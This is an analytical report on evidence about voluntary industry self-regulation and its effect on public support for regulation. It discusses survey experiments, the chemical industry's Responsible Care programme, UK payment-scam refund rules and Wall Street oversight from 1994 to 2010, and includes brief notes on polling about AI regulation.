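Participants read about either plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. A comparison group then read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, while the others read a text similar to the already-handling-it argument. According to the retail version, Swiss shops saw themselves as environmental pioneers, were already redesigning their packaging and had promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, nearly 5% of all Swiss household plastic waste. Some of these participants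 then read what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. It quoted experts who said that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones.

The accusation lowered agreement that the companies' measures were effective by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text. But it hardly changed support for government action. Support for a law to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly. Support for making companies report publicly on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

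One reason may be that many people already wanted a law. In the comparison group, average support for restricting disposable products was 5.1 out of 7, which left limited room for an increase. Readers of the retail article also became more likely to hold consumers responsible for the problem, and Kolcava suggests this may have replaced some demand for government action.

In the same experiment, the companies' claims on their own did not significantly lower average support for either kind of law, compared with the neutral text. The margins of error are consistent with a fall of up to about 8 points on the 100-point scale that Malhotra and colleagues used, which is less than the 12 to 20 points by which activists' support fell when every company took part.

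The effects varied with people's politics and environmental concern. People on the political left and those most concerned about the environment tended to want less government intervention after reading the companies' claims, and the accusation only returned their support to about the comparison group's level. Among people on the right, the claims did not reduce support for intervention, and the accusation tended to increase it. Kolcava treats these patterns as exploratory because the experiment did not assign people their politics.

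Kolcava concludes that a public accusation is unlikely to shift opinion enough to break up a broad but weak voluntary scheme, and doubts that rules requiring transparency would be enough. Kolcava instead recommends ambitious targets and deadlines, with a provision for binding rules if companies miss them. But the experiment tested only the effect of reading one article once, and a long scandal covered in many stories might have a larger effect.

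### Whether the results fit together

The experiments' headline findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments described different situations. Malhotra and colleagues found large effects when participants knew that every company had joined. Kolcava's text described retailers as a group and named two as examples, but did not say that all were taking part. In the American data, partial participation had only a small effect, and Kolcava's margins of error are wide enough to include an effect that small.

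The proposed laws also differed. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require a practice some companies had already adopted. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about bans that went much further than the voluntary measure. As in Denicolò's model, early adoption suggests that a practice is affordable, which strengthens the case for requiring it everywhere but does much less to support a ban on the product.

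If this is right, an industry can more easily use voluntary measures to oppose a strict bill than to oppose one that copies its own code. But no study here varied both participation and the strictness of the law, so the explanation remains a guess that fits the results. It also doesn't account for everything. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, report the reassuring effect in a different setting, companies' conduct abroad.

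The studies partly agree on how responses differ by politics. The people in Kolcava's study who cared most about the environment responded most to companies' claims, and Audubon affiliates and petition signers responded more than officials did. A campaign for an environmental law would need the support of people like these. They may have responded more simply because their support started higher, since someone who already opposes a rule can't become much less supportive of it.

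All of these studies measured what people said shortly after reading a text. Signing a petition, giving money or voting on a bill takes more effort than answering a survey, and interest groups try to change people's minds before they act. A 14-point fall in support among surveyed officials could become a much smaller change in how they vote, though it could still decide a close vote.

### AI and online platforms

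No experiment published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have tested whether voluntary safeguards reduce support for regulating AI or online platforms. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) came closest in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with a conjoint survey experiment in seven countries. Participants judged policy packages whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. People generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation.

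The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also found that American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. These figures don't show whether support for required review would fall among people who had just heard that every leading AI company already tests its models. Malhotra and colleagues made that comparison for tuna and cars.

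In the same poll, support for banning local data centres dropped from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards instead, and only 6% of voters wanted data centres with no AI rules at all. People can therefore stop supporting a ban while still wanting regulation. If an AI experiment asked only about a ban and support fell, researchers could conclude that people were satisfied with companies' voluntary measures when they actually wanted a milder law.

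## Comparing firms inside and outside voluntary schemes: chemicals and UK payment fraud

Researchers can estimate whether a voluntary scheme reduces harm by comparing firms that joined it with similar firms that stayed outside. Survey experiments can't show this, though they can show whether voluntary action makes people less keen on a law. If members cut their pollution by 10% while non-members cut theirs by 6%, the obvious estimate of the scheme's effect is 4 percentage points, since members would probably have cut about 6% anyway.

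Even those 4 points could be misleading, because firms choose whether to join. Firms that were already improving may sign because it requires nothing extra of them, making the scheme look effective. The scheme may also look useless, even if it helps its members, because firms with bad records joined to deflect criticism. A scheme can also change how non-members behave, for example by drawing activists' attention to them, in which case they no longer show what would have happened without it.

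If a law later makes the promises compulsory, researchers can also compare the years before and after it. This avoids the problem of firms choosing whether to join, but it mixes the law's effect with everything else that changed at the same time.

### Responsible Care and toxic releases

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is well suited to comparing members with non-members, because only some chemical companies belonged to it and the 1986 disclosure law required both groups to report their toxic releases. The industry's main trade association created the programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

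All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme, which included six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures rather than specific results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing cuts in waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

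King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of the same size in the same industry. The 130 firms that belonged to the programme in 1990 were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest, and their plants were dirtier than those of their peers.

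After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the typical spread in firms' yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer significant. Few firms joined or left, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The results are decent evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, and weak evidence that it slowed it down.

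Over the same ten years, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Firms outside the programme improved at least as fast as its members, so the fall is not proof that the programme worked. Without the comparison with non-members, a trade association could have cited the accurate industry figure as proof that it did.

Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have worked mainly on non-members, by focusing outside attention on them. If so, it reduced pollution among non-members, which makes it look less effective when members are compared with them. But the disclosure law's first figures came out only months before the programme began, and their publication could explain the change just as well.

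### A larger estimate, and a success

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, by the economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), dealt more directly with the problem of who joins. It covered 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and relied on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. For example, if local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the programme's requirements then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. Only the Louisiana plant's membership has changed, so any later change in its pollution is more plausibly due to the programme.

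On this basis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. One possible reason is that firms could improve their reputation by joining without paying to cut pollution.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's others, which is doubtful when engineers share what they learn. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, mostly found no significant difference in pollution per employee, though some analyses found increases of 7–9%. None of its average estimates showed a significant reduction, and the main one ruled out a reduction of more than about 2%.

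The programme did much better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with non-members that looked similar, the estimate dropped to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

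The same scheme, with the same members and no penalties, appears to have failed on pollution but succeeded on plant safety. The firms' own interests may explain the difference. An explosion destroys a company's property, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A lawmaker in the 1990s could reasonably have relied on the industry more for plant safety than for pollution control.

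### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that the programme had since changed, replacing its old codes with a modern management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the programme required members to obtain third-party certification. King later wrote on a Tuck School of Business page that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

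In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the emissions of members and non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. This may be because an auditor who checks a management system can approve a plant that follows every procedure and pollutes as much as before. Lawmakers who hear that a scheme has independent audits should therefore ask whether the auditors measure the harm or only check procedures.

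The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, still publishes self-reported results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 39% cut in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions. These figures cover only members, so they can't show whether the programme made any difference, and neither can the halving of emissions in the 1990s. Intensity can also fall while total emissions rise, if output grows quickly enough.

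### Britain's voluntary refund code

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, perhaps by posing as a seller or an investment adviser. British rules already required banks to refund payments that customers had not authorised, but did not cover these payments because the victims had approved them. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

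The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) brought together industry and consumer representatives to write a voluntary code, which took effect in May 2019. Firms that signed promised to look for scams, warn customers and refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when the customer had taken too little notice of a warning. The Lending Standards Board oversaw the code, and customers could take disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Responsible Care had offered the public no comparable promise of a specific result, and no comparable way to complain to an outside body.

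By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions, so banks could make an unusually good case that they were already handling the problem. Opponents of a mandatory rule could also argue that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or tempt some to report scams that never happened. The banks' trade association, UK Finance, has continued to object that only banks refund victims, although most scams start online or through telecoms companies.

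In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and non-members refunded 17%. The non-member figure excludes TSB, which had not signed the code but had its own refund guarantee. Including TSB, which refunded about 80%, raises the non-member rate to 48%. This implies that TSB's customers suffered roughly half of all losses among non-members' customers.

The gap between members and non-members is 51 points if the comparison is the 17% figure, which covers customers whose bank had made no refund promise of any kind. It is 20 points with the 48% figure, which also counts a bank that chose to refund generously without signing the code. The 48% figure is the fairer comparison for someone who wants to know what signing added, though even the 20-point gap may partly reflect which banks were willing to sign.

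The code's main weaknesses were coverage and consistency. Non-members tended to have the highest fraud rates, on payments both sent and received. Among members, refund practices varied considerably, so a victim's chance of a refund depended on which bank they used. In 2023 Parliament passed a law requiring the PSR to make refunds compulsory.

### The mandatory rule

The rule came into force on 7 October 2024. It applies to almost every firm whose accounts can send or receive money through Faster Payments, the system behind most instant bank transfers in the UK, and a similar rule covers a system for large transfers. A victim's bank must usually refund up to £85,000 within five business days, and may deduct up to £100. The bank can refuse if the customer was not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. Which?'s *How scam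 refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the PSR originally planned a limit of £415,000 and lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

The rule bound firms that had never signed the code, and it made the firm that received the stolen money pay half of the refund. Under the code, receiving firms were supposed to stop criminals from using their accounts, but they generally did not refund anyone when they failed. Having to pay half therefore gave even the code's most generous members a new reason to stop criminals from using their accounts.

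The PSR hired Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the result. The PSR had an interest in the answer because it was paying for a review of its own policy. But it also compelled 23 firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments, to supply monthly data from April 2023 to September 2025, and this gave much better evidence than a voluntary survey could have. Frontier Economics also conducted 25 interviews.

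Refunds rose from 54% of the money lost to 65%. The PSR's headline figure is higher. It reports that firms refunded 88%, or £316 million, in the rule's first 18 months (PSR 2026), but this excludes losses that the rule does not cover, such as payments abroad. The 65% is the better guide to how the rule changed victims' chances of a refund, because Frontier Economics could calculate it in the same way for the earlier period.

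### Why refunds still depend on the bank

Refund rates still varied widely between firms a year after the law gave them the same minimum duties. Former members of the code refunded between 48% and 94%, and former non-members between 21% and 45%, so every former member refunded a larger share than any former non-member. (Frontier Economics counted TSB with the members here.)

Some of this gap comes from how firms record their data, and some from customers who lost money in ways the rule does not cover. But firms also used their discretion very differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used that exception. Non-members deducted the optional fee in 93% of cases and members in 53%. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of their claimants as vulnerable. Some banks also refunded more than the law required, and members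 refunded an average of 37% of the money above the £85,000 limit.

Most former non-members raised their refund rates, several of the larger ones by 17 to 27 percentage points and one small firm by about 45. A law can improve the firms that ignored a voluntary code without bringing them level with those that signed it. The pattern is also to the credit of the code's members, many of whom evidently refunded customers for reasons other than legal duty.

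### Whether fraud fell

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP fraud over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in April to December 2023, a drop of £73 million a year. Total payments grew, so fraud fell further as a share of them, from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025 as small purchase scams became more common.

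UK Finance reports the opposite trend, a 19% increase in APP fraud in 2025. The two figures are compatible because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 came from scams that predate the rule. Once Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date and excluded investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

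Grouping scams by payment date is the right way to judge whether the rule prevented fraud, but to keep the comparison consistent, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Those scams accounted for 80% of the money lost in the 2023 data. The remaining 20% includes many of the largest frauds, and nobody yet knows whether those fell.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall was due to the rule. The rule applied to the whole market on the same day, so there were no non-members to use as a comparison. Frontier Economics instead examined whether fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. It ranked firms by their 2023 fraud rates and looked at how those rates changed.

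| Firms, by fraud rate before the rule | Change in rate of fraud received | Change in rate of fraud sent |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest | Down 52% to 94% | Down 43% to 88% |
| Five lowest | Down 23% at best, no fall at some | From down 36% to up 64% |

The prospect of paying refunds could explain this pattern. But firms with the worst figures in one period often improve in the next because bad luck seldom repeats, as King and Lenox noted about polluters. The increase of up to 64% among firms that had sent the least fraud looks partly like the same effect in reverse. Some non-members also had underdeveloped fraud controls and might have caught up anyway.

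The interviews help separate these explanations. One non-member said the rule led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls and was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. The firm built new detection models and began holding risky payments, and its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. A member of the code said the rule had sped up some improvements but had not "fundamentally led us down a different path". Both members and non-members reported stronger checks on incoming money, where the rule had created a cost for all of them.

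Firms that want to justify spending on fraud controls have some reason to attribute it to a regulator, so their accounts are not conclusive, but they are consistent with the data. Frontier Economics calls the rule a "key driver" of the fall and says it was at least partly responsible, but does not estimate its share, and this assessment seems about right. The number of scams began to fall after the PSR published the final rule in December 2023 but before it took effect, which suggests that firms responded to a rule they knew was coming.

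In this market, a poor place in a published ranking seems to have influenced firms less than liability for half of a refund. From October 2023 the PSR published figures comparing how the largest banking groups dealt with APP fraud. Firms used them to see how they ranked against competitors, but few cited them as a main reason for doing more, and there was no clear sign that customers left the banks that did badly.

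### Costs and displaced fraud

So far, little evidence supports the fear that refunds would make customers careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5% because they had confirmed the customer was lying. Those numbers may understate the problem, as some firms said they suspected more false claims than they could prove and found the caution exception difficult to use. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt the fear. Only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed in January 2025, and the rest could hardly have become careless because of it, though this may change as awareness grows.

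Total spending on refunds did not rise, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount lost to fraud. But firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year more on fraud prevention, claims handling and compliance. Most could absorb the cost. The change in refund payments was more serious for three firms, and equalled 2.6% of revenue at one of them.

Frontier Economics set those costs against the fall in fraud, then added two rougher estimates.

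| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured fraud | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit on these figures | +17 to +29 |
| Scams not yet reported, if they fell at the same rate | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit with both additions | −4 to +8 |

International payments are outside the rule. Losses from scams that used them were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed believed criminals were changing their methods. Even on the highest estimate of firms' costs, the rule would break even as long as it caused less than about 90% of the rise in these losses. Frontier Economics judges the overall benefit to be positive, mainly because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. This judgment is plausible but depends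 on a forecast that nobody can check.

Losses from scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also leaves out, grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million. The growth began before the rule was final, and the main fraud figures already include many of these losses, so adding the full increase as a further cost would count some of it twice.

The result suggests that the law had a smaller effect than the 21% fall implies, but it does not show that the voluntary code was enough. In the year after the rule, victims recovered a larger share of their losses, and the firms with the worst fraud rates improved greatly. By Frontier Economics' figures, consumers gained about £73 million a year, £39 million from higher refund rates and £34 million from avoiding losses that banks would not have refunded.

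Evidence also supports UK Finance's objection about where scams start. About 69% of APP scams, accounting for 30% of the money lost, originate on online platforms, which pay none of the refunds. This is a reason to extend responsibility to other industries, but the objection would have applied to the voluntary code too. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR planned to open a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the policy.

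### Zelle and the share of payments reported as fraud

Defenders of Zelle, a US instant payment network owned by seven large banks, similarly argue that more than 99.9% of payments go through without a report of fraud or a scam. Even if true, this is weak evidence about victims, because the denominator includes every rent payment and shared restaurant bill, and the count misses people who never report. On a network with 3 billion payments a year, 0.1% would mean 3 million reports. The figure also leaves out refunds. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee found that three of the owner banks had reimbursed 38% of the money that customers disputed as unauthorised in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the network's operator and the same three banks that December, alleging that their customers had lost more than $870 million to fraud over seven years. It dropped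 the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator that August, alleging that weak safeguards had allowed more than $1 billion in fraud.

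## Official records of voluntary oversight on Wall Street, 1994–2010

Financial crises are too rare for researchers to compare firms inside and outside a voluntary scheme the way they compared chemical plants and British banks. Most of the evidence on Wall Street comes from government auditors and regulators, who recorded what firms promised, whether they kept those promises and which powers officials lacked. Some of these officials were judging their own agencies, so their explanations should be read more cautiously than their figures.

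A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a company defaults. In over-the-counter trading, two parties negotiate a contract privately instead of using an exchange. Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before lenders lose anything.

### The Derivatives Policy Group

In May 1994 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, reported on the fast-growing derivatives market. GAO (1994) identified 15 major US dealers: seven banks, five securities firms and three insurers. Regulators could examine the banks' derivatives business and require the banks to hold capital against it. They had neither power over the securities firms' and insurers' derivatives business, which was run through affiliates outside the regulated company.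 GAO feared that the sudden failure of one large dealer could endanger others and lead to a taxpayer-funded bailout. It urged Congress to require federal regulation of all major dealers, starting with these affiliates.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities firms, had required so much capital against over-the-counter contracts that firms had a reason to move the business to affiliates. The firms told GAO that they voluntarily set capital aside for these affiliates because credit-rating agencies and trading partners insisted on it. One dealer wrote that dealers' credit checks exceeded what "might reasonably be imposed by any regulator". It added that a low official standard could do harm, since weak dealers would meet it and claim to be safe.

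In March 1995 six securities firms, known as the Derivatives Policy Group, signed the voluntary agreement that Maxwell and colleagues later cited. The firms promised to follow guidance on internal controls and to send quarterly reports to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Each report listed a firm's 20 largest credit exposures but named the customers only if a regulator asked. The firms also used their own computer models to estimate the loss they would exceed in only one week out of 100. Bank regulators multiplied a similar estimate to set a minimum level of capital, but the six firms rejected that step.

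SEC chairman Arthur Levitt preferred this arrangement to a law. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had resisted asking for legislation partly because he "would not know precisely what to ask for". Ten months earlier, GAO had made fairly specific suggestions, including capital standards and annual examinations.

In GAO's follow-up study, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), SEC and CFTC officials confirmed that they had received every report promised under the agreement up to August 1996. Five of the six firms were reporting. The sixth, CS First Boston, was exempt because the Bank of England regulated its derivatives affiliate. Outside auditors reviewed the firms' models but gave no opinion on them, because there was no accepted standard for judging them. The agreement had no procedure for dealing with a firm that stopped reporting. Officials told GAO that the firms had reason to comply because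 regulators oversaw other parts of their business and a breach would damage their reputations.

Voluntary oversight appeared to cover more business in the press than in GAO's figures. The Los Angeles Times gave the six firms a share of over 90%, but GAO's report gives that figure as the five reporting firms' share of business among securities firms alone.

| Major US dealers, end of 1995 | Contract volume ($ billion) | Share of volume | Federal oversight of the derivatives business |
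|---|---|---|---|
| Seven banks | 15,809 | 67% | Examinations and capital rules |
| Five securities firms | 6,966 | 29% | Limited required reporting, plus the voluntary reports |
| Three insurers | 985 | 4% | None |

Regulators already supervised the banks, so the fairer comparison excludes them. Without the banks, the agreement covered 88% of the volume in the regulatory gap that GAO had described. The other 12% belonged to the insurers, whose contracts had grown fivefold in five years. GAO called the insurers' dealer affiliates "virtually unregulated". These volumes measure the face value of contracts, which is a poor guide to how much a firm could lose, so the insurers could still pose a serious risk despite their small share.

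The agreement's effect is hard to judge because nobody had set a measure of success. Regulators certainly learned more about the five firms. But neither agency could examine the affiliates, order changes or impose capital requirements, all powers that a law could have granted.

### From GAO's closing note to the Dodd-Frank Act

GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) called for federal regulation of all major dealers. GAO's public record of its recommendations lists this one as closed and not implemented. GAO explains that, in the absence of a major market catastrophe, the group's voluntary action "has replaced the urgency for congressional action". GAO was thus acknowledging that a voluntary agreement had weakened the case for the law it had requested. The recommendation covered insurers, but no insurer had signed the agreement.

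The note describes the political mood but does not show that the agreement stopped a bill. Members of Congress introduced six bills on derivatives in 1994, and all failed before the firms announced their agreement. Talks with the SEC presumably began before the announcement and may have had some influence. But Republicans also won control of both houses that November, which made new financial regulation less likely in any case. Four more bills had appeared by mid-1996, and none had got beyond committee. At most, these documents support the claim that the agreement gave lawmakers who already doubted the need for a law a respectable reason to wait.

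In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the US central bank that deals most closely with Wall Street, brought together the fund's trading partners, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. The 14 included all six members of the Derivatives Policy Group or their successors.

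The group's reports were badly suited to revealing this kind of danger. Each firm ranked its exposures after subtracting collateral, the cash or securities a customer hands over as protection against default. A fund that covered its current losses with collateral might never reach any dealer's top 20, even if its collapse would hurt all of them at once. The missing names would have made it even harder to notice that several dealers had the same customer.

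Two years later Congress did roughly the opposite of what GAO had recommended. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted most over-the-counter derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from SEC and CFTC oversight, apart from some powers to pursue fraud. A major reason was legal certainty, because futures generally had to trade on an approved exchange, and a court that classed a private contract as a future could make it unenforceable. GAO had reported this worry in 1996, after the CFTC penalised an energy trading company for selling illegal off-exchange futures. In 1999 the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC jointly recommended an exemption. The 1995 agreement may have made an exemption seem safer, but GAO's records contain no evidence that it influenced the vote.

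American International Group (AIG) was one of the three insurers on GAO's list. At the end of 1992 it had contracts with a face value of $198 billion, less than 2% of the 15 dealers' total. Its derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, later sold large numbers of credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. Many of these swaps covered mortgage-linked securities. When those securities lost value, the buyers demanded more collateral than AIG could provide, and in September 2008 the government rescued it with an initial loan of $85 billion. Losses in AIG's separate securities-lending business added to the crisis.

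GAO named the parent company and not the unit, but the unit was the sort of affiliate that GAO had described as unregulated. By 2008 the unit was no longer entirely unregulated, because AIG had set up a small savings bank, which made the federal Office of Thrift Supervision responsible for overseeing the whole group. That office had the authority to question the swaps business and later conceded to Congress that it had misjudged the risk. AIG's collapse therefore supports GAO's original warning, but it also shows that filling a gap in the law does little if the new supervisor misses the danger. It is weak evidence against the Derivatives Policy Group, whose agreement never covered AIG.

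In July 2010, 16 years after GAO's recommendation, the Dodd-Frank Act required the main dealers in these contracts to register, hold capital and report their trades. It also sent many standard contracts through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. It is uncertain whether an earlier law would have changed the crisis much. *Policy perspectives on OTC derivatives market infrastructure*, a New York Fed staff report by Duffie, Li and Lubke, argues that over-the-counter derivatives were not a central cause, although the market's complexity and secrecy made excessive risk-taking easier. The report also says that regulators lacked a clear view of how firms were using the contracts. The 1995 reports were supposed to reduce that problem.

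### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

In 2004, the SEC made a more ambitious attempt to close the gap for securities firms. Under its Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, a large investment bank could let the SEC supervise its entire group, including the parent company and the affiliates that dealt in derivatives. In return, according to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007), the firm could calculate the capital of its regulated brokerage under alternative rules. These relied on the firm's own risk models and usually let it hold less capital there.

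The firms had a second reason to join. The main regulatory threat came from the European Union, which was about to impose its own supervision on foreign financial groups that had no comparable supervisor at home. An American firm could avoid this by accepting the SEC's offer to supervise it.

Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, the five largest independent investment banks, all joined the programme. The SEC examined the applicants and issued reports on them between November 2004 and January 2006. Among other faults, it found that some firms had miscalculated their trading partners' credit ratings and that some internal audits had not followed up on recommendations. The SEC then monitored whether the firms made the changes it had recommended.

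Bear Stearns was the first to fail. In March 2008 its customers and lenders lost confidence, and its cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in three days. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend, with support from the Federal Reserve. A few days later the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, wrote to international bank supervisors that Bear Stearns's capital ratio had stayed above 10%, the level at which American banks counted as well capitalised.

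The firm calculated that figure under rules the SEC had approved, and it may well have been correct. But a capital ratio compares a firm's capital with its estimated risks. It does not measure whether lenders will keep renewing their loans, and Bear Stearns depended on loans that it had to renew constantly. The ratio also depended on the accuracy of the risk estimates. SEC chairman Cox told the Senate in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008) that before the spring of 2008, neither investment banks nor commercial banks had modeled a complete collapse of the mortgage market.

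On 26 September 2008 the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, released two reports on the programme. The inspector general found that Bear Stearns had complied with the capital and liquidity requirements, which raised doubts about whether the requirements were adequate. SEC staff had known that the firm held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that some of its risk managers lacked expertise in mortgage securities, but the staff had made little effort to limit these risks. The SEC had also approved most of the five firms for the programme before it finished inspecting them.

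Cox announced the end of the programme the same day. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that a firm's freedom to leave whenever it liked weakened the SEC's authority even while the firm stayed. He attributed the inspector general's main findings to this lack of legal power.

A supervisor will hesitate to press a bank to give up profitable business if the bank can withdraw from supervision. After Bear Stearns failed, the SEC and the Federal Reserve devised much harsher tests of whether firms could survive a loss of funding. Even then, Cox told the Senate eight days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt only that officials had "urged" investment banks to hold far more capital and liquidity than the standards required.

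But his explanation was also convenient for the SEC, because blaming the law put less blame on the staff of an agency he had chaired since 2005. The inspector general's account suggests instead that the staff saw the problems and did not press the firm to fix them. Neither of Cox's statements gives an example of a firm that refused a request or threatened to withdraw. All five firms stayed in the programme until they were taken over, went bankrupt or became bank holding companies. Participation was therefore more stable than Cox's criticism implies, though the option to leave could have made supervisors timid even if no firm used it.

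Cox's testimony contains the best evidence against his conclusion. The programme had borrowed its methods for measuring capital and liquidity from commercial banking, he said, "with unfortunate results similar to those experienced in the commercial bank sector". Supervision of commercial banks was compulsory, yet IndyMac and 11 other banks and savings institutions had failed that year under supervisors with full legal powers. The government had also taken over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had a federal regulator too. If Congress had given the SEC legal authority in 2004 and changed nothing else, the agency would probably have enforced the same inadequate standards.

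The comparison with commercial banks is limited because investment banks had no insured deposits and, until March 2008, could not routinely borrow from the Federal Reserve. This made them more vulnerable to runs, which was a good reason to require more of them than of ordinary banks. A law would have let regulators do so and stopped firms from withdrawing from oversight, but it would not have ensured that regulators had the judgement to act in time. On the evidence available, the voluntary design was a serious weakness, but weak supervision and poor standards were at least as important.

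### The backlog of unconfirmed trades

A few of the same officials and firms did much better with a narrower problem. After a derivatives trade, the two sides should confirm its terms in writing so that each knows what it has agreed to. As trading in credit derivatives grew quickly, confirmations fell far behind, which an official at Britain's financial regulator called "an accident waiting to happen". According to GAO, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades at the end of September 2005, more than they made in a month. Of these, 97,650 were more than 30 days old.

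The backlog had two main causes. Dealers and customers were still faxing each other documents and checking them by hand, and customers, especially hedge funds, often transferred their side of a trade to someone else without asking the original dealer. The dealer might learn of the transfer only when a quarterly payment arrived from an unfamiliar party. These transfers accounted for 13% of trades but 40% of the old backlog.

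Contracts already required a dealer's consent before a transfer. Dealers did not enforce this, because a customer could take its business to a less strict rival. Each dealer would have been better off if all had insisted on consent, but none wanted to be first. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade association, had published a standard transfer agreement in 2002 and guidance on good practice in 2004, with little success.

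In September 2005 the New York Fed called the 14 dealers to a meeting with their American and foreign regulators. The following month the dealers committed in writing to dated targets for reducing the old backlog, and they beat all of them.

| Date | Target reduction | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | | 97,650 | |
| January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
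| April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 2006 | | 5,558 | 94% |

Each of the 14 firms individually met the first target, according to the New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Progress in Credit Derivatives Markets* (2006). The total backlog, including recent trades, fell less sharply, by 76% to 37,306. Monthly trading grew by nearly half over the same period, so a quiet market doesn't fully explain the drop.

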